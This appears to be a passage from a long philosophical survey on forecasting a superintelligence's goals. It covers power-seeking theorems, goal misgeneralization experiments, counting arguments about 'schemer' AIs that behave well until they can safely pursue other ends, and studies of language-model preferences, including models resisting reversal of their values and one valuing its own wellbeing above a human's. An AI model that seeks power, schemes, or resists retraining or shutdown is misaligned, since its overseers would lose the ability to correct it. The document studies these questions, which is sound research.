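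He thinks the forecast is more useful for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every lottery available to it, so no other position could offer it more. Suppose an agent could get its favourite outcome with 99% probability by taking power. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, taking power is worth at least 0.99, and the agent would decline only if it could do about as well without it. The milk carrier could do about as well without power because it needs only a shop and a clear road, but an agent that wanted to rearrange the solar system could not.

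### Doubts about counting goals

The claim that power promotes most goals depends on what it means to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines one account based on probability and another based on fit, and argues against using either to support the dangerous forms of convergence. On the probability account, whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. A machine that builds its own power station is more likely to compute a trillion digits of pi than if it did nothing, but perhaps less likely than if it rented some computers. Gallow and Tarsney avoid this problem by comparing the expected utility of the options in a particular decision, but a forecaster then needs to know what the options are.

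Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting goals at all. Suppose the robot's designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the robot can never leave, in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are still three rooms, a robot with independent random values would choose Dreamland 80% of the time. By the theorem's logic, designers could make a machine harmless by adding more dream states. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, but then we can infer little from the number of states in the designers' model, and we have to know which differences the agent cares about. Nielsen's 1998 point about dividing up possible futures led to the same difficulty.

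Thorstad also asks why the rearranged goals should matter. If a robot values being off at 10 and the rooms at 4, 2 and 1, it will let people switch it off, and the 18 other arrangements have no effect on its choice. They would matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad imagines himself choosing between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. He could also have blackmailed or murdered her, so under most rearrangements of his values he would prefer a crime. This does not mean he was lucky to avoid becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random.

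Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem is therefore a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals, and that person should give it less weight as they learn more. If 95% of possible goals favoured resisting shutdown, but training nearly always produced goals from the remaining 5%, the 95% figure would be a very poor forecast.

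Thorstad is optimistic about that process. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to experiment on. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan. But according to the orthogonality thesis, a mind could understand people's wishes perfectly and not share them. The model was also only answering a question and had no opportunity to carry out the plan.

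### A forecast of means

Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with most goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. He uses himself as an example. He would find money useful and hopes for a monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Tarsney's results support the first claim and, under ideal conditions, the second. None of the theorems establishes the third, which depends on how much an agent cares about what other people would lose if it gained power.

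Even a successful forecast would leave out most of what people want to know. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to pursue convergent goals by methods nobody had thought of. He also warned that a machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits than destroying them would.

If a machine trying to cure diseases and one trying to compute digits of pi were equally likely to start by building computers, watching a machine build them would not reveal which goal it had.

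## Forecasting wants from how the agent was made

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 exchange, Bostrom argued that predicting the world after the Singularity might only require working out what the creators of the first superintelligence will want. He reasoned that people will create it, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology would then let it make the world fit those values.

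### The track hypothesis

Bostrom thought this left a fairly small number of possible futures. A forecaster would list the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives. His park benches would not be on the list, because it is hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build a machine that wanted them. For each value on the list, Bostrom called the state of the world that maximized it an attractor. If the makers cared only about pleasure, the attractor would be a universe whose matter was arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He named this view the *track hypothesis*, because events that started along a track toward one of these attractors would follow it to the end.

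A forecaster who picked the right track might still be unable to describe where it led, since it could be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. The hypothesis also needs three things to be true:

1. The makers can specify the values they want the machine to have.
2. The machine acquires those values.
3. It keeps them as it becomes more capable.

If each of these has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Otherwise, the machine wants something its makers did not choose, and knowing their values may not help much. Bostrom was more confident than that in 1998. He thought a superintelligence could get unintended values by accident only if somebody made a serious mistake, and that it would "of course" not change its most fundamental values later.

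By 2012, Bostrom had made the designers' success an explicit condition for predicting an agent's goal. He called this "predictability through design competence". If we can suppose that the designers will give the agent a stable goal they chose, and we know who they are and what they want, we can predict its goal before it exists.

### Specifying a goal or copying one

Even predicting who the makers will be is hard. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist in 1998, so anyone using the method then would have had to guess the values of the people who would work there. Makers also disagree with one another, and what a company wants from a product may have little to do with what anyone there would want for the universe.

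Even if the makers agree on what they want, they still have to express it, and people leave most of their values unspoken. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic example in which someone tells an AI to make dinner but doesn't think to rule out the family cat, which the AI cooks when it finds the fridge empty. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made this problem easier because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, which teaches them that people don't eat their pets. Makers no longer have to write out every such rule, so most of the difficulty now lies in getting the machine to share people's values as well as know them.

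An upload might avoid both problems, because it might start with the motives of the person copied. Bostrom called this "predictability through inheritance" and thought the upload might keep some of those motives after it was enhanced into a superintelligence. A forecaster could then use what we know about that person and about people in general.

Bostrom warned that copying, running or enhancing a person's brain could easily corrupt its values. Suppose engineers reproduce every connection in a woman's brain but leave out the effect of a hormone that influences how attached she feels to her children. The copy might remember her children perfectly but not miss them. Even a perfect copy would live in very different circumstances. Her friends have seen how she behaves with a job, neighbours and one body, so they have limited evidence about what she would want if she had a thousand copies of herself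 and nobody could refuse her anything.

### Different goals, the same training

The makers of current AI systems train neural networks rather than writing a goal into a program or copying a brain. A network's behaviour depends on the strengths of its internal connections, which the makers adjust until it does well on their tests. In reinforcement learning, they score the network's actions with a number called the reward and adjust the connections to make high-scoring actions more likely. The reward is used to change the network, but the network will not necessarily want the reward or whatever the makers had in mind when they chose it.

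Forecasting an agent's goals from its training can go wrong even in a simple video game. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game, rewarding them only for getting the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

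They still picked up some coins, because a coin often lay in their path. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random placement, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent earns the same reward in every training level whether its goal is "get the coin" or "go right", so more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. A forecaster who knew only the reward would have predicted an agent that wanted coins. One who had also studied the levels could have seen that both goals fitted, as did others such as reaching the wall, but could not have told from the levels alone which goal the agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to show that "go right" explained the agent's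 behaviour better than reaching the wall did.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from plain incompetence, as when an agent loses its skill in an unfamiliar level and walks into the lava. To identify goal misgeneralisation, they compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a routine without one. If the path is more likely under a goal but earns little reward, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong thing.

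Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when the substitute is simpler than the real one or yields reward more often. This helps a forecaster, but only a little. In one experiment they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour mattered more than shape for this agent, and nobody could have worked that out from the reward.

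In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key, so it was always worth picking one up. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent treated an instrumental goal, collecting keys, much like a final one.

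The coin problem was fairly easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, so that going right was not enough, agents became much better at going for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

An agent's makers can therefore rule out a wrong goal with fairly few examples, if they think of it and can build a situation in which it would lead to different behaviour from the intended goal. Building such a situation is easy when the wrong goal involves coins, but not when it would change the machine's behaviour only once the machine was too powerful to stop.

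### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make a much more alarming prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises it, future AI trained with anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to natural selection.

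Evolution produced people who want food, sex and love because, among our ancestors, those who wanted these things had more children. With contraception, many people now have sex often but have few or no children, and they do not feel that they are failing at anything. Even an observer who knew exactly what evolution selected for would have been wrong to expect a species that cared above all about its number of descendants. Similarly, an AI might acquire wants that merely correlated with high scores in training, and its makers might not notice until it found a new way to satisfy those wants.

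The example of contraception shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, and that the difference can stay hidden for a very long time until technology exposes it. But it is a single case, and training differs from evolution in ways that could matter. Training changes a network's connections directly, whereas evolution could change only genes, which have a rough and indirect influence on what a brain later learns. Evolution also could not prepare people for contraception before it existed, while engineers who see an agent run past a coin can change the levels it trains on. Finally, our ancestors had no idea of genes, so they could hardly have wanted to spread them, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from AI.

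These are good reasons to expect training to come closer to its target than evolution did, but it can still fail. Training also changed the coin agent's connections directly, and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

The analogy is also a poor guide to *which* wants will emerge. Someone who had studied our ancestors closely might have predicted that their descendants would love sweet food, but probably not that they would invent sweet drinks with no sugar in them. The critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory, and the analogy would fit any strange preferences an AI turned out to have.

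### Whether one can count the possible goals

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue more generally that an AI would pursue something other than what its makers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. A forum post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, spells out the kind of reasoning this suggests. On this reasoning, a superintelligence will have some of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of those goals are compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to think that training selects for that fraction, we should expect the superintelligence's goals to fall outside it.

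Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this kind of counting argument. They mainly criticise the claim that training will tend to produce "schemers", AIs that behave well only until they can safely pursue other ends. Those who make this claim argue that schemers could have almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers than honest machines, and training should therefore usually produce a schemer.

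Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about arithmetic. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 sums out of 100 million. The answer to any sum is one of 19,999 numbers, so the number of possible ways to answer the remaining sums is

19,999^99,999,008

If training picked one of these at random, the network would almost certainly get the 992 sums right and almost everything else wrong. But networks trained on this problem can add numbers they have never seen.

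Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new cases by rewarding them for doing badly on those cases. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training with the same examples produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right, although many of the bad networks had connections quite similar to its own. So training is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit the examples than others.

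Alex Turner, the first author of the theorem about keeping options open, agrees. He has jokingly cited two of his own papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments. He thinks a relevant argument would have to count the settings of a network's connections that lead to each kind of behaviour, instead of the behaviours themselves. Nobody yet understands networks well enough to do that.

The parody succeeds against the counting argument, but it is weaker evidence that an AI will learn the right goal. The new sums were the same sort of problem as the old ones. The coin agent also did well on new levels of the old sort, and went wrong only when the coin was no longer by the right-hand wall. To predict what a network will do in such a case, we have to know which of the goals that fit its training it learns most easily, and we can't find that out by counting possible goals.

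Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal at all. On their view, it learns many habits, each triggered by certain situations, and people describe the result as a goal when that is convenient. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots. In a pond where the black dots are usually flies, the frog eats equally well either way, and Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about what it really wants. Consistent with this view, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the coin agent that chose the moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

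If this is right, forecasters should study the training data and expect more of the behaviour it contains. That method is sensible in ordinary circumstances but less reliable in unfamiliar ones. A frog that snaps at dots will go hungry in a room where somebody is tossing black beads, whether or not we call the dots its goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which habits would guide behaviour in situations unlike the training, and a superintelligence would probably be in such situations much of the time.

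### Measuring what present systems prefer

Researchers can also question the finished systems. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices:

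P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is how much the model values an event on average, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x is worth one unit more than y and each σ² is ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and their preferences were more consistent. Preferences form a cycle if a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a painting and a painting to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Over 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had valued most.

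Some of the values were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a·ln N + b to the value of saving N people. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They noted that the model might deny preferring one country to another if asked directly.

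Such rates need careful reading. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate is

e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

where b₁ − b₂ is the preference between one life in each country. When *a* is 1, a rate of ten requires a difference of 2.3 units. When *a* is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. A model that paid little attention to the number of people would therefore appear to value some lives far above others, even if it had only a slight leaning towards one country's name.

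Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when the model does not have to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of the same countries on a five-point scale whose middle answer was "no preference", and it chose that answer for every pair. When they removed the middle answer, a ranking of countries appeared again. In other tests on several models, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people of different countries.

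This makes it hard to say that GPT-4o simply values Japanese lives more, but it does not quite show that the model is impartial. Its makers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal, and it could give that answer whenever it is an option and still favour some lives over others when it isn't.

### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) followed this up in *Incoherent Values?* with tests that are harder to pass. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the earlier descriptions, made seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A better version should never win a smaller share of these comparisons than a worse one, so a model fails if the fourth version wins 50% of the time and the fifth wins 48%.

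OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases when it answered at once and 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both ways, at 54.1% and 74.3%. So coherence did not simply rise with size here, although Mazeika and colleagues had found that it did. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, and it relies partly on another AI model to judge which versions are better. But it is closer to what a forecaster needs than a ranking of 500 fixed events, which may not extend to choices that nobody has yet put to the model.

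In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked whether models will work for what they say they prefer. They ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations as entries in a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund something if its entry won, sometimes something the model had ranked high and sometimes something it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the writer had been promised.

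| What differed in the instructions | How often judges preferred the work |
| --- | --- |
| A highly ranked reward instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The promised reward made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could do better work, since they did when asked, and they responded somewhat to what the sponsor would fund, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. In this experiment, a model's training predicted its behaviour better than its own ranking did.

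In a third study, *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models two tasks at a time and had them start on the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Having such an answer lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so by the chess formula a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time.

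Some of these preferences are presumably what the makers wanted, such as favouring questions where the models could be very helpful and avoiding ones that might lead to harm. Others look accidental. Wang and colleagues point out that makers often reward models for doing tedious work, and that nothing obvious in training explains why models would rather do almost any job than one in real estate. Models from ten different companies had rather similar tastes in questions, which matters for the track hypothesis. Mazeika and colleagues had also found the values of larger models converging, and suspected that this was because the models learn from overlapping text. A forecaster might then learn more from that text than from the wishes of any one company.

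Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then had an AI compose questions that would call for the same sort of writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others in the comparison, which people had written. This was the strongest preference they found, but also the most doubtful. It could mean that models enjoy some subjects, or only that they tend to choose whatever they were most likely to write anyway. The models also like well-written questions, so the AI's prose may account for part of the result.

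### From these systems to a superintelligence

All these experiments measure what particular systems chose in particular tests. Using them to predict what a far more capable mind would want means assuming that its preferences will resemble those systems' preferences, or will keep changing in the same direction. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. If that trend continues, a superintelligence might have very definite wants, but it could want different things from the models tested so far.

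The comparison with a child also makes this method look more reliable than it is, because a new AI system is usually not a more mature version of an old one. Its makers may train it on different data, for different tasks, and by a different procedure. Language models got much of their character from imitating human writing. If later systems learned mostly by trial and error, as the coin agent did, they could resemble earlier models much less.

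A superintelligence might also fail to keep its original values, even though most agents have some reason to protect their goals. Bostrom mentions that an agent might delete part of its goals if that part was unlikely to matter enough to justify storing it. Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs that models protect their values by asking them about futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower, especially when the reversal concerned something they valued strongly. This evidence again comes from models' answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models resist change. Developers can still retrain models, and in one experiment Mazeika and colleagues moved a model's political preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

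Retraining keeps the makers' values relevant only while people do the retraining. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines would have to pass on its values to the next. If each generation did so with 95% reliability, the original values would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. A forecaster using Bostrom's method would then need to know what the machines wanted, and whether they were any better than people at instilling it in the machines they built.

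## Forecasting wants from reflection or moral truth

A machine's initial values would matter much less if careful thought eventually led every mind to the same values. A forecaster could then ignore the machine's makers and ask what any sufficiently clever mind would conclude. Yudkowsky believed something like this in the 1990s, and in December 1998 Alejandro Dubrovsky asked him online what chain of logic had led him to seek the Singularity.

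### An argument that starts from no values

Yudkowsky (1998) answered with an argument meant to assume no values. If no goal has value, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility cannot affect a decision. People may therefore act as if at least one goal has value, even if they don't know which. Yudkowsky concluded that people should create a superintelligence, because it could find out which goals have value and would then do what is right.

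The first half of the argument fits in a short sum. Let p be the probability that something has value, and let D be how much better choice A is than choice B if so. The expected advantage of A is

p × D + (1 − p) × 0

If D is positive, A comes out ahead whether p is 90% or 1%.

The second half depends on three claims:

1. Moral questions have answers that do not depend on who is asking.
2. A superintelligence could find those answers.
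3. Having found them, it would act on them.

Yudkowsky stated the first claim openly and expected the true morality to be "as strange and alien as quantum physics". He supported the second by saying he saw no way to find the answers without a superintelligence. His only support for the third was, "I don't see anything else for a superintelligence to do."

The forecast depends on the claim that a superintelligence would act on the moral truths it found. Without that claim, we could predict only that it would know what was right. People who sell fake medicine usually know that they shouldn't, but they do it anyway. Someone might be nearly certain that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence could find them, but see only a 20% chance that it would act on them. That person should give the forecast a probability of at most 20%.

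In *Singularity Analysis*, from the same year, Yudkowsky had given a fuller reason. He thought that goals with a logical basis would outlast arbitrary ones as a mind rewrote itself. Once a mind lost an arbitrary goal, nothing in its reasoning would bring the goal back, but it could work out a logical goal again. If a mind has a 1% chance of losing its love of chocolate each time it redesigns itself, the chance that it still loves chocolate after 500 redesigns is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Yudkowsky made fun of people who expected to enjoy chocolate after the Singularity. He gave an 85% chance that there was some point beyond which the logical goals were certain to outlast the arbitrary ones.

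This reasoning works only if a mind can derive at least one goal from logic alone. If it can't, every goal is arbitrary in Yudkowsky's sense, and the mind could not rediscover any of them. A mind that loved chocolate would also have a reason to protect that love, similar to Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill, but this reasoning treats the loss of a goal as an accident that nobody tries to prevent.

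Yudkowsky thought the forecast could also fail if a superintelligence became certain that no goal has any value and then stopped acting. He gave this a "moderate probability."

Even if his argument had succeeded, it would not have helped much in predicting what a superintelligence would do, because he insisted that nobody knew the right answer. He thought people's fate depended on whether the new minds would still need resources, value humans, and upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die. If they valued humans but would not force them to change, people might live on in a simulated world until they grew up. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and they changed every month.

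The theory did yield one prediction, that superintelligences built by rival companies would end up wanting the same thing, but it gave no way to work out what that thing was.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated objective morality as only a possibility and looked for a design that would work whether or not it existed. He wrote that people would like to find "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", meaning an argument that could give goals to a mind that had none. He had relied for a year or two on the chance that such an argument existed, but stopped when he realised that a mind might need some starting content to find even an objective morality. Someone would then have to supply that content, and an AI without any values would be poorly suited to do so.

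He proposed to base the AI's values on what people have in common. He described a person as having three layers: mental machinery that nearly all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. The AI's values would ultimately rest on the first two layers, not on the personalities of its programmers. He argued that if everyone's wishes were combined, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each concerns a different person, while wishes for fairness would reinforce one another, like the light waves in a laser.

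Selfish wishes cancel out when each person wants the same thing for themselves alone, as with "I should own the solar system". They cancel less well when many people share them. If most people in a country want to take a minority's land, their wishes add up. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that such wishes belong to the personal layer, or that people would drop them after correcting their mistakes, but then the result depends on how much correcting the AI does.

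Yudkowsky abandoned objective morality gradually. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he tried to show that much more capable people would never run out of things to enjoy, because they could keep moving on to harder problems. But he allowed that an objective morality, if one existed, might have nothing to do with fun.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, published in September 2008, Yudkowsky explained what had gone wrong. He wrote that he had thought of value as a kind of stuff, and of a meaningless life as containing none of it. But a choice depends only on differences in value, so a world where everything is worth 100 cannot affect a choice any more than a world where everything is worth 0 can.

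The argument also leaves out a case that does not cancel out. There may be no morality that would convince every possible mind, but people still care about their children and would be right, by their own standards, to protect them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an objective good exists and a superintelligence would find and pursue it, for a gain of 1. In the other 90% of cases, no such good exists and the superintelligence destroys everything people care about, a loss of 1 by their standards. The old argument counts that loss as zero, so building the machine has an expected value of +0.1. If human standards count, the expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

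Yudkowsky traced the error to an assumption he had not noticed. He had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out, and had assumed that this compelling force was what people mean by "right". In *Could Anything Be Right?* he also questioned whether a superintelligence could find the right answer at all. He had supposed that a mind with no built-in values was bound to find it because it was so intelligent. He had not asked where the mind would get a procedure for doing so if its programmers could not write one, or write a program that would lead to one.

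He was describing his younger self from memory, which he said he did not trust, and he refused to reread his old writings. But the message to Dubrovsky shows that he remembered the argument well. His retraction shows that the argument was bad, but a bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and some philosophers defend this one on better grounds.

### The case for moral convergence today

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. A realist can extend this argument to machines. A machine able to outwit humanity would have to know a great deal of mathematics, which people learn about by reasoning rather than by sight or touch. On this view, it would be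 odd if a mind that reasoned brilliantly about everything else failed only at morality.

On this view, being able to imagine a superintelligence devoted to paperclips proves little. We can also imagine a superb biologist who rejects evolution, but we don't expect good reasoning to produce one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is sceptical of the orthogonality thesis, argues that such a machine would have to understand moral philosophy better than any human, if only to deceive people, and yet never use that understanding to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

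A realist who thinks people already know some moral truths can also predict more than Yudkowsky could in 1998. If agony is bad and any superintelligence would discover this, we can expect it to try to prevent agony.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because mathematical errors lead to practical failures. If a machine gets its sums wrong, the bridges it designs will fall down, and the machine or its makers will notice. But a machine can give no weight to other creatures' agony and still succeed at everything it is trying to do. Removing contradictions from its beliefs would not be enough to change this. A consistent egoist and a consistent altruist could both reflect for a thousand years without finding a contradiction, and each might keep roughly the values he started with.

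Some realists reply that reasoning can grasp new truths, as well as make a mind's existing beliefs more consistent. People have reasoned their way out of attitudes that evolution probably gave them, such as indifference to strangers. But they started with some sympathy for others, so their progress does not show that a mind without any sympathy would make the same discovery.

Realists also have to explain why discovering moral truths would change what a mind wants. Many of them say that a fully rational agent is moved by the reasons it recognises. But if there could be someone like Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about agony he will feel on future Tuesdays, then skill and factual knowledge do not guarantee the kind of rationality this forecast requires. One could define "superintelligence" to include that rationality, but it would then be an open question whether the machines people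 build will be superintelligences.

Clever, callous people are weaker evidence against convergence than they seem. They may be weak-willed, or not nearly clever enough, and even they usually care about their own pain. Language models that discuss ethics sensibly are weak evidence in favour, because they learned from human writing. The evidence would be stronger if separately built systems, trained on very different material, agreed on a moral conclusion that nobody had taught them.

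### What people would want if they knew more

A forecaster can use extrapolated preferences without believing in moral truth. These are what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected longer. They are a guide to what a superintelligence would want in two situations: when it grows out of a person, and when people succeed in building it to want what they would want on reflection.

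In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton worked out a version of this idea for individuals. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who has unlimited powers of reasoning and knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and Railton concludes that drinking them is in Lonnie's interest.

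Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want *for Lonnie*, not for himself. Lonnie-Plus already knows his way everywhere in the city, so he does not need a guidebook, but he might well want Lonnie to have one. This makes him a good adviser. A forecast, however, requires knowing what Lonnie would pursue for himself if he became Lonnie-Plus, and Railton's theory does not cover that.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, updated his earlier account of what a friendly AI should aim at by extending the idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who knew this would give him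 box B.

Yudkowsky names three difficulties in extrapolating a person's wishes. "Spread" is uncertainty about where the extrapolation leads, "muddle" is conflict among the wishes it produces, and "distance" is how far the result lies from anything the person would now recognise as his own. Fred's wish is unusually easy to extrapolate because it involves almost no spread, muddle or distance. One fact settles it, and he would agree at once. All three could be large if we asked instead what Fred would want after ten thousand years of study.

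An AI facing these difficulties could refuse to act when the spread was too great and leave the matter to people. Refusing to act doesn't help a forecaster predict what a mind will want, so he can say only that he does not know.

Extrapolation also needs a rule for deciding which changes in a person count as improvements. In a comment on Yudkowsky's posts, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that by "I should do X" Yudkowsky meant that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky replied in *Morality as Fixed Computation* that this was not what he meant. He asked readers to imagine an AI told to "Do what I want". The AI might comply by altering the programmer's brain so that the programmer wanted something easier to provide.

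Information can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A man who learned in vivid detail how his stomach works might lose his appetite, but this would not show that he had been wrong to want dinner. If he learned the same facts in a different order, or from a more cheerful teacher, he might want different things. We therefore have to specify what kind of reflection we mean before we can predict what someone would want "on reflection".

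### Whether the informed self has a definite answer

David Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that the idea of a fully informed self may not make sense. To choose well between two lives, this self would need to know what each is like to live. One might be the life of a woman in a closed religious village who has never seen any other way of living. Someone who remembered ten years as a nightclub singer could not experience the village as that woman does, because part of her experience is not knowing what else there is.

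One might wipe the informed self's memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. But the person who woke with them would still have to compare the lives from some point of view, and it is unclear which. She might prefer the village if she woke with the villager's temperament, or the club if she woke with the singer's.

Connie Rosati made a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). She pointed out that appreciating a life takes a certain character as well as facts. A monk may need patience and a love of silence to see what is good about his life, and a gambler may need the opposite traits to enjoy his. No one could fully have both characters at once, so no one could be fully informed about both lives.

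These are strong objections to an adviser who must judge every possible life. They matter less for ordinary choices, since Lonnie needs to know only one fact about milk. One could also replace the single adviser with several, each of whom fully understands one kind of life, and let them vote. But voting does not always produce an answer. Suppose three advisers rank a village, a club and a university like this:

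| Adviser | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Village | Club | University |
| B | Club | University | Village |
| C | University | Village | Club |

The village beats the club, the club beats the university, and the university beats the village, each by two votes to one. The outcome then depends on which pair is voted on first.

Sobel and Rosati also doubted that an informed self would have any authority over the original. Rosati asked why a person should care about the wishes of someone whose character might be quite different from hers. Sobel suggested that an informed self might see an ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and think the original would be better off dead. Railton can reply that the informed self has to consider what would be good for the original in the original's own position. Yudkowsky's condition that people become more like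 the people they wish to be also partly answers the objection, because it rules out some changes of character that they would hate.

For a forecaster, whether there is a definite answer matters more than whether that answer has authority. A prediction of what a woman would want after a thousand years of growth could be correct even if it horrifies her. Her horror matters to the forecast only if she responds by refusing to grow or by building a different kind of machine. But if the outcome depends on the order in which she learns things, the forecaster must also know that order, and nobody could know it a thousand years in advance.

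### Foreseeing one's own changed wants

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives reasons to doubt that people can forecast what they would want if they were greatly changed by imagining it. She describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main real-life example is having a first child. A man who doesn't want children can't imagine exactly how he would feel about his own, and once he has them he may want quite different things from life.

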